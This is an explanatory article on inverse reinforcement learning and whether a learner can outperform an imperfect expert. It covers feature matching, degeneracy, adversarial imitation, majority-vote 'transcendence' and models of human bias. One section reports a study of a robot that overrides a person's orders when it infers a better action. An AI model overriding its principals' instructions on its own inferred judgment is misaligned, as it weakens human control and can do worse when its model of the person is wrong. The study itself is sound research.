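# Can inverse reinforcement learning outperform the expert it learns from?

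## Learning an objective from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers the objective behind observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the program instead infers a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour, then trains on that function. The expert may be a person or another program and, despite the name, need not be especially good at the task.

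Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and derived three algorithms for it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and supplying the reward from which engineers could build a capable agent. The second use exists because rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. They admitted that they could drive competently but could not state the right trade-off with any confidence, so showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying the reward.

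An expert may pursue a goal imperfectly, so a policy trained on the goal inferred from the expert's behaviour might do the task better than the expert.

### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after taking each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

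Following a policy produces a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return of that run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Runs of the same policy differ by chance, so the policy's value is its expected return, the average return over all the runs it might produce. A demonstration is one recorded run of the expert.

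Much of the theory adds an assumption about the form of the reward. Abbeel and Ng suppose that each state has a list of measurable features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). The features are known and the weights w are not. Because the weights are constants, they come outside the expectation:

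value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·µ(π)

The vector µ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature when a program follows π. Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are, so Abbeel and Ng could base an algorithm on matching the expert's feature expectations.

A linear function of the features can express any reward function if each state-action pair has its own feature. The features themselves can also be complicated, such as the internal activations of a neural network.

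### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels and its policies are described by two features, parcels delivered and smoothness of ride. The expert, E, drives it by remote control and has feature expectations (4, 4). Three other policies are available. A has feature expectations (6, 5), B has (8, 2) and C has (7, 4). The table gives the value of each policy under three possible pairs of weights, with the weight on parcels first.

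| Policy | Feature expectations | Weights (0.2, 0.8) | Weights (0.6, 0.4) | Weights (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (expert) | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A | (6, 5) | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| B | (8, 2) | 3.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| C | (7, 4) | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Each candidate is best in one column. If the two weights are non-negative and add up to 1, A is best when the weight on parcels is below 1/2, C is best between 1/2 and 2/3, and B is best above 2/3. When the weight on parcels is below 1/3, B scores lower than the expert, E, because its ride is much rougher, even though it delivers twice as many parcels. Someone who knows all four vectors but nothing about the weights cannot tell which policy the robot should run.

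### Copying actions and inferring rewards

The most direct way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and fits a policy by supervised learning, with the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It needs no access to the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with IRL, which recovers a reward and needs the environment, or a model of it, to find a policy that is optimal for that reward.

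The standard criticism of behaviour cloning is that the learner's mistakes can compound. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that training covers the states in the demonstrations, and a small mistake such as a misaligned grasp can put a robot in a state that no demonstration contains. There it is more likely to make another mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the usual calculation. Suppose a task lasts H steps, the reward for each step is at most 1, and the cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps along the expert's path. The learner then makes about εH mistakes, each of which may lose up to H in reward. The total loss can therefore be on the order of εH², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple it.

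Foster and his co-authors showed that this overstates the problem in many cases. If training uses a logarithmic loss and the expert is deterministic and applies one rule throughout the task, the bound on the learner's lost reward grows only in proportion to H. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the lost reward did not grow with the length of the task once they had put rewards on a common scale. However, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in continuous control can compound exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure prevents this.

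Besides correcting the expert's slips, IRL seemed to promise learning that transfers to new situations. Abbeel and Ng started from a premise of reinforcement learning as a whole, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A driver who memorises another's steering will crash because the traffic is different each time, whereas a preference for clear lanes applies in any traffic. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the same contrast between learning to turn right at one junction and learning which features of a route the expert cares about.

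Succinctness also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried reward. Any move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Their method had only 64 weights to learn, and it approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A rule that repeated the expert's action in every cell it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two simpler copying rules, which used one pattern of action for a whole region, never reached that level because no such pattern could reproduce the expert's behaviour.

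The most ambitious promise of inverse reinforcement learning is that the learner can outperform the expert. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that if a learner can work out what a poor demonstrator intended, it should in principle do better than the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's actions, good or bad, without representing the intention behind them.

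Inferring a reward adds no information to the demonstrations, however, and later theory has clarified what it can gain. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied language models trained on human preferences, where engineers also choose between fitting a policy directly and fitting a reward first. They proved that, under idealised conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the set of rewards under consideration is exactly as rich as the set of policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a related equivalence for demonstrations. Given unlimited data, a common form of IRL picks the same policy as a maximum-likelihood fit restricted to policies that are optimal, up to some deliberate randomness, for some reward in the class. Swamy and colleagues' experiments best supported the explanation that fitting a reward first helps because, for many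 tasks, a good reward is simpler than a good policy, which narrows the search to policies that serve some simple goal. This sharpens the old argument from succinctness, and it gives IRL an advantage only where the true goal is simple in the terms available to the learner.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes problems in which a learner can provably match the demonstrator's reward even though it cannot clone the demonstrator.

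### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The main obstacle to inferring a reward has been plain since Ng and Russell's paper, which gave it the name degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes any observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem that describes this set. Write the reward as a list R with one number per state, let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and let P_a be the table for taking action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

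(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of starting in each state and following the policy. The condition therefore requires that taking action a once and then following the policy is never better than following the policy throughout. Every R that satisfies this condition is a possible explanation of the behaviour.

The reward R = 0 always fits the expert's behaviour, because an agent that receives no reward for anything has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever it does is optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh regard such rescaling as harmless, like a switch from dollars to cents. They distinguish it from the case where two substantively different rewards both fit because the expert never faced a choice that would tell them apart.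 Observing the expert in several well-chosen environments can remove that kind of ambiguity, although the all-zero reward will still fit in every environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing environments that reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

More data from a single environment does not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that if two rewards produce identical expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. They add that this ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same result when used. If a learner is only meant to find an optimal policy, it needs a reward with the right optimal policies, but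 that reward can be wrong in other respects.

How a reward function ranks suboptimal policies matters when the expert is imperfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in every environment, except a trivial one with a single state and two actions, there are two reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. Even a flawless expert's behaviour therefore does not determine how the true reward, the one used to judge performance, ranks suboptimal policies.

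An algorithm needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Without such a rule, the output can be useless. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a solver may return a reward that is the same everywhere.

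In the delivery robot example, a learner that assumes the expert is optimal can choose a badly wrong reward. The weights must make E at least as good as A, B and C, and the comparison with C alone requires the weight on parcels to be zero or negative. If it is zero, the comparisons with A and B force the weight on smoothness to be zero too. The rewards that fit include the all-zero reward and weights such as (−1, 1), which penalise the robot for each parcel it delivers, but none that values deliveries. The learner can therefore mistake an expert who was trying to deliver parcels, but was mediocre at it, for one who was avoiding them.

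### What counts as better than the expert

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, define two ways to outperform a demonstrator. A learned policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations. It extrapolates beyond the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the highest return among them. The optimum, which is the highest expected return any policy can reach, limits how much a learned policy can improve on the expert, so no policy can outperform an expert who is already optimal.

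Suppose that the true weights for the robot are (0.2, 0.8) and that three recorded runs of the expert have returns of 3, 4 and 5. Policy C, with an expected return of 4.6, beats the average demonstration but not the best one. Policy A, with 5.2, beats both and is the best of the available policies. Under weights of (0.9, 0.1), A's expected return would be 5.9, still above the expert's expected return of 4 but well below B's 7.4. A report that a program "outperformed the expert" can describe any of these outcomes. The best demonstration is usually the stricter test, and it gets stricter as the expert records more runs, because a single lucky run can raise the return that the learned policy has to exceed on average.

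All these comparisons use the true reward. A high score under the learned reward proves little, since the learner trained its policy to get one. Experimenters therefore normally choose tasks whose true reward they know, and hide it from the learner. In the locomotion tests of *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, for example, Brown and colleagues scored each policy by the distance a simulated robot travelled. The comparison is impossible when no one has specified a true reward. Abbeel and Ng also taught their program five styles of driving in a simulator, from careful to deliberately reckless, with two minutes of demonstration for each. The program recognisably reproduced every style, but Abbeel and Ng had not specified a true reward for any of them, so they could not score its driving by one.

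## Why matching the expert limits the learner

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper gives a guarantee about the learner's return under the true reward, which the learner never observes. The guarantee holds because the learner matches the expert's feature expectations, but this match also prevents the learner from doing much better than the expert. Many later methods also try to match the expert in some way, so they share this limit. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quality of the demonstrations as a performance "ceiling" that remains even when imitation is perfect.

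### Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm

The learner needs a list of features, some demonstrations and a reinforcement learning program that can find the best policy for any reward function. Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of their method. The simpler one, the projection algorithm, has six steps:

1. Total up the discounted features in each demonstration and average the totals. The result is an estimate of µ_E, the expert's feature expectations.
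2. Pick any policy to start with, compute its feature expectations and call them µ̄.
3. Set the weights to w = µ_E − µ̄. The weight is then positive for features that the expert accumulates more of and negative for features that the expert accumulates less of.
4. Stop if the distance between µ̄ and µ_E, which is the length of w, is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.
5. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations.
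6. Draw a line from µ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations, move µ̄ to the point on that line nearest to µ_E, and return to step 3.

When the algorithm stops, µ̄ is a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies it has tried. A program can achieve this average by picking one of those policies at random before each run, using those averaging weights as probabilities, and following it until the run ends. The reward weights in step 3 are a guess at the expert's reward, and they change every round. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the true reward.

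Suppose that the delivery robot has only the four policies E, A, B and C, and that the algorithm starts from A, whose feature expectations are (6, 5). The expert's are (4, 4), so the first weights are (−2, −1). Under these weights E scores −12, A scores −17, and B and C score −18 each, so E is the best policy. The line from A to E ends at µ_E, so the distance falls to zero and the algorithm stops. It has replaced a policy that delivers more parcels and gives a smoother ride than the expert's with the expert's own policy.

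The guarantee takes one line to derive. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights w* add up to at most 1, so the length of w* is also at most 1. For the final policy π,

|value of π − value of expert| = |w*·(µ(π) − µ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The learner does not need to know w*, because the bound holds for every w* of the permitted size.

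Since the expert's feature expectations are only an estimate, the full theorem also says how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

For the grid task with 64 regions and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance of landing within 10% of the largest possible return. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance, so the formula is very conservative.

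Abbeel and Ng described the learner's performance as "comparable to or better than" the expert's. However, the absolute value in their derivation limits any improvement in the final policy to at most ε. Syed and Schapire pointed this out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, writing that the learner will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

One way around the upper bound, within Abbeel and Ng's own paper, is for a designer to inspect the policies and choose one instead of mixing them. For any true reward, at least one policy in the set is no more than ε worse than the expert, and it may be much better. A designer who looked at A and E would presumably choose A. The improvement would then come from the designer's knowledge of what the robot is for, which the demonstrations did not supply.

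### Why departing from the expert is risky

A better algorithm could not guarantee more than matching the expert's performance from the same information. The argument assumes that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its feature expectations, so its advantage over the expert is w·d, where d = µ(π) − µ_E is the policy's feature expectations minus the expert's. A guaranteed improvement requires a policy at least as good as the expert under every reward consistent with the learner's information. The argument also assumes that if this information is consistent with weights w, it is consistent with −w too.

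If a policy's feature expectations differ from the expert's by d, its advantage over the expert is w·d, where w is the vector of reward weights. When d is nonzero and the possible weights cover every direction, some w makes w·d nonzero. Reversing w reverses the sign of the advantage, so the policy does worse than the expert under either w or −w. Only a policy with d = 0 never does worse than the expert, and its advantage is always zero.

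For policy A, d is (2, 1), so A beats the expert by 1.6 if the weights are (0.6, 0.4) and loses by 1.6 if they are (−0.6, −0.4). A person would dismiss the second possibility because a delivery robot is meant to deliver parcels. But the learner has only two columns of numbers and can't tell whether the first counts parcels or collisions. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the worst case is a loss of 2 for A, 3 for C and 4 for B. The expert's own policy is the safe choice because its loss relative to the expert is always 0.

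A learner that doesn't require a guaranteed improvement is not much better off. If it considers w and −w equally likely, the average of w·d is zero for every policy, so it has no reason to expect a gain from departing from the expert's behaviour. The demonstrations provide some evidence about w, since the expert presumably prefers its own behaviour to most alternatives. But the usual way to use that evidence is to assume that the expert is optimal or nearly so, and under that assumption no policy can beat the expert by much.

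The third premise is the easiest to replace. If we know that more parcels and a smoother ride are both good, we can rule out (−0.6, −0.4), and A then beats the expert under every remaining set of weights. An explicit model of the expert's errors can also break the symmetry.

### Maximum-entropy and adversarial methods

Many policies can share the same feature expectations, so matching them does not single one out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a way to choose in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). The later, causal form of their method, described in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), selects the policy whose actions are most random given the past, among all those that match the expert's feature statistics. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) justifies this choice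 on the grounds that, if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the most random one keeps the expected prediction error lowest.

This rule only chooses among policies that already match the expert. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, all those policies have the same value, so choosing among them cannot raise it. Ziebart and colleagues accordingly offered "the same performance guarantees as existing methods".

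Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), known as GAIL, replaces hand-made features with the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the objective as

minimise D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ sets the size of a bonus for randomness. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Two policies with identical occupancy measures earn the same return under every reward function of states and actions, linear or not. A perfect match therefore rules out any improvement at all. In practice Ho and Ermon wanted only an approximate match, because an exact one would forbid every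 action that happened to be missing from a limited set of demonstrations.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, described these methods as a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy π and a discriminator chooses a function f that scores states and actions. For runs of T steps, the payoff is

U(π, f) = (1/T) × (expected total of f under π − expected total of f under the expert)

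The discriminator is trained to increase U by finding a score on which the learner and the expert differ, and the learner is trained to reduce U. The scores act as costs, so a learner would beat the expert if it could make U negative for the true cost.

The symmetry here is an assumption that the set of functions is "closed under negation", meaning that if the discriminator may choose f, it may also choose −f. Whenever the learner does better than the expert on f, the discriminator can switch to −f, on which the learner does worse by the same amount. The learner's best result is therefore U = 0, which it can reach by copying the expert's policy. Swamy and colleagues proved that a learner within ε of this solution falls short of the expert by at most 2εT. Because the discriminator can use either sign of every function, the same inequality limits any gain over the expert to 2εT.

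In *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, an article about the paper, Swamy says this analysis covers methods including behavioural cloning, GAIL and maximum-entropy IRL, though behavioural cloning has a different payoff. He also says the learner's goal is to match the expert's performance.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that min-max IRL is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Min-max IRL looks for a reward under which the expert falls as little as possible short of the best policy, when each policy's return includes a bonus for randomness. Maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL both build on this formulation, so the equivalence identifies their common target more exactly as a distribution over whole runs that is as close as possible to the expert's. The equivalence also holds with limited data if the environment is deterministic. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse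 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had described a narrower equivalence, for long runs and rewards that are linear in the features.

This target does not include the true reward. If the set of candidate rewards is too simple to reproduce everything the expert does, the closest policy will differ from the expert's and might be better or worse, but we can't tell which from the loss.

### A reward that contains the expert's mistakes

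It is difficult to learn a good reward from a flawed expert and then optimise it fully, because IRL normally selects a reward for how well it explains what the expert did. Ziebart and colleagues describe the task as finding a utility function under which near-optimal behaviour will "closely mimic demonstrated behavior". If the demonstrated behaviour includes mistakes, a reward that explains it well has to make the mistakes look worthwhile.

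In an extreme case from their proof, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take any policy that gives action a probability p(a|s) in state s and define the reward as β log p(a|s), where β is the size of the bonus for randomness. The policy is then optimal for that reward plus the bonus. Suppose an expert at a junction turns the correct way 80% of the time and the wrong way 20% of the time. With β = 1, the correct turn earns −0.22 and the wrong turn −1.61. The optimal policy still turns the wrong way 20% of the time, because the reward is calculated from the expert's own action probabilities.

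A restricted set of rewards leaves less room for this but does not prevent it. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The learned reward gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81. It also gave collisions a small positive weight of 0.009, although the demonstrator had been indifferent to them. For a careful driver, the weight on collisions was −0.077. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the individual weights.

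Brown and colleagues argue in their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations that choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely can produce a superficial reward that overfits to the demonstrator's suboptimal behaviour. Removing the ambiguity of IRL does not solve this problem. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a unique reward for each expert policy, but that reward must be consistent with the policy, so different mistakes lead to a different reward.

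Assuming that the expert is optimal can even leave the learner far below the expert. If an optimal expert sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both must be equally good. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) considers algorithms that rely on this reasoning. If the expert is suboptimal and takes a bad action only rarely, such an algorithm can take it as often as the good one. The paper constructs a two-action task in which the resulting loss grows in proportion to the task's length, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do without limit.

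### Averaging out random errors

The limit follows from the objectives described above and does not apply to all imitation. Training may also miss its objective and produce a learner that outscores the demonstrations. In Brown and colleagues' tests on a simulated hopping robot, GAIL averaged about 2,700, although the best demonstration scored 1,168. A more systematic exception occurs when the learner imitates many experts who make different mistakes.

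Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained language models to play chess by predicting the next symbol in records of human games. Each model had 50 million parameters and received no ratings, no rules and no view of the board. Each learned only from players below a certain rating. The researchers then estimated the models' own ratings from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

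The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it has learned. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest learned probability. The two successful models outperformed the experts in their data only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified case, that a model trained on unlimited data cannot outperform the best expert at temperature 1. It reproduces the average of the experts' move probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

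Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. Suppose a single expert chooses at random among four actions 40% of the time and otherwise picks the best one. The expert then takes the best action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, so a learner that always takes the most probable action makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works for any expert who errs uniformly at random, as long as the expert does not always act at random. This does not contradict the symmetry argument, because the learner no longer matches the expert and relies on the extra assumption that common actions are better than rare ones. If the players had been trying to win but the model scored higher for losing, lowering the temperature would have made its score worse.

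In chess, most of the benefit came from a minority of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a stronger player who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. In common positions, moves were indeed less varied in the data that included stronger players. The researchers add that their results concern removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

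In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same mechanism on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest, then trained the language model GPT-2 on sentences these experts generated. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. On a typical question only 20 of the 100 experts were right, but the other 80 rarely agreed on a wrong answer.

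Abreu and colleagues also found a second way for a model to outperform its experts, which does not require the experts' errors to be independent. If experts write mostly about what they know, the correct answer is common in the data even when most experts would get the question wrong. For two experts, they proved that the combined model can beat both only if, on balance, each expert contributes more of the data where that expert is the better of the two.

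### Errors that experts share

Voting is much less useful when errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes to which N correlated ones are equivalent:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6, and no number of voters is worth more than 3.4. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides a case from outside imitation learning. A majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

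The method of combining actions matters too. Averaging steering angles, unlike voting on them, can turn two good actions into a bad one. In a simulated test that Swamy describes, a drone learned from an expert who sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. An algorithm that matched the mean of the expert's actions flew the drone straight into the first tree.

IRL often learns from a single demonstrator, whose mistakes are unlikely to be independent from one run to the next. Brown and colleagues expect a cloned policy to perform about as well as its demonstrator on average, and at best slightly better if the mistakes are spread roughly uniformly at random. If an expert took the wrong turn at a junction 80% of the time, a learner that chose the expert's most common action would take the wrong turn every time.

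## Inferring the goal behind the expert's mistakes

A learner that knew how its expert errs could discount the errors, work out the goal and pursue it better than the expert does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that any improvement IRL makes on the expert has to come from this step. A more accurate model of what the expert does only brings the learner closer to copying the expert. To do better, the learner also needs a model of the expert's mistakes, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". That model determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to throw out.

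### Treating mistakes as noise

The most common error model assumes that the expert is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. In state s, the expert takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum is over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β controls how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and when β is large, the expert takes the best action almost every time. When β is above 0, the expert makes a mistake less often the more expected return it loses.

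With two actions, only the gap between their values matters. If the expert takes the better one with probability p, the formula gives

gap = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the expert picks the left-hand route 73% of the time and the learner assumes that β = 1. The learner infers that the left-hand route's reward is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A policy that maximises the inferred reward picks the left-hand route every time, so it avoids the expert's average loss of 0.27 per choice.

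For the expert who turned the correct way at a junction 80% of the time, the formula gives the same gap as the reward used by the learner that repeated the expert's mistakes. That learner kept the bonus for randomness when it trained its policy, but here the learner drops it. The improvement therefore comes from treating the expert's randomness as error.

The learner does not need to know exactly how noisy the expert is. If it assumed β = 2 in the example, it would infer a gap of 0.5 and still always choose the left-hand route. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that, with unlimited data, a wrong value of β never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. Villin and colleagues likewise note that misjudging how random the expert is only rescales the inferred reward.

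### A robot that does better than its orders

In a single state, this method only takes the expert's most common action. It is more useful when the same reward weights apply to many different choices, because each choice then provides evidence about the others.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a simple case where a person orders a robot to take one of several actions in each round, and the robot decides whether to comply. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the person knows the weights. A robot that follows every order performs exactly as well as the person. A robot can instead estimate the weights from all the orders so far and take the best action under that estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that if such a robot has a correct model of the person and uses the average of the weights it considers possible,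 its expected reward is never lower than the obedient robot's, and is higher in at least some rounds unless the person is perfectly rational. With enough orders, it approaches the best possible performance and complies only when the order is optimal.

A less rational person leaves more room for improvement but also gives noisier evidence about the weights. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot eventually gained more from people who erred more, but took longer to do so.

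These gains depend on the robot's model being right. When Milli and colleagues hid some relevant features from the robot, it could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm, and the robot still converged to the best performance. The researchers also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and, from each order alone, infers the weights that make that order most likely. If it has the right features, some set of weights will usually make the ordered action the best choice, so the inferred weights should nearly always lead it to take that action. If they often don't, its features are probably wrong and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

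Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, are less hopeful that noise models can help a learner outperform the demonstrator. They accept that such a model can recover the goal when the demonstrations are slightly suboptimal in the way it assumes, but they write that in general it cannot produce a policy much better than the demonstrations.

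### Mistakes that look like preferences

If an expert usually takes the wrong turn at a junction, the noise model assigns that turn the higher value, and the optimised policy does worse than the expert. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that, provided the expert takes every action at least occasionally, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the expert's most frequent action in every state is optimal. The expert's errors need not follow the exponential formula that Boltzmann rationality assumes.

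People make many habitual mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, a common bias called the planning fallacy. The noise model cannot represent this bias, and it cannot distinguish a student who wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

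In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar problem. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing brings a reward that the learner has to infer, and there is a slight penalty for finishing later. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last. After she had waited six days, a learner that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second learner, given the same behaviour, allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight the immediate future, and never became confident that Alice did not care.

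False beliefs cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk.

Steinhardt and Evans add that checking predictions may not reveal the problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model with the correct goal but a few small errors elsewhere could easily score lower, so selecting the more accurate model would favour the wrong goal.

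Recent papers make the same criticism of noise models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers. It objects that a fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform noise, and proposes giving less weight to comparisons likely to reflect a bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model does not describe limited reasoning, because choosing with exactly the model's probabilities would require perfect knowledge of each action's value.

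That paper studies experts that are still learning the task. It finds that we can't recover an expert's full preferences if we know only that its average regret will approach zero, because its behavior may not show how it ranks the inferior actions. Assuming Boltzmann rationality does give a bound on the error in the inferred reward, and this bound depends on how often the expert visits each state.

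A learner that knows about an expert's bias can learn more from that expert than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour does not reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to a learner that knows about the optimism.

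### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot infer both the bias and the goal from behaviour alone, however much data it has. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. Even if the learner knows the person's policy π completely, it can establish only that p(R) = π.

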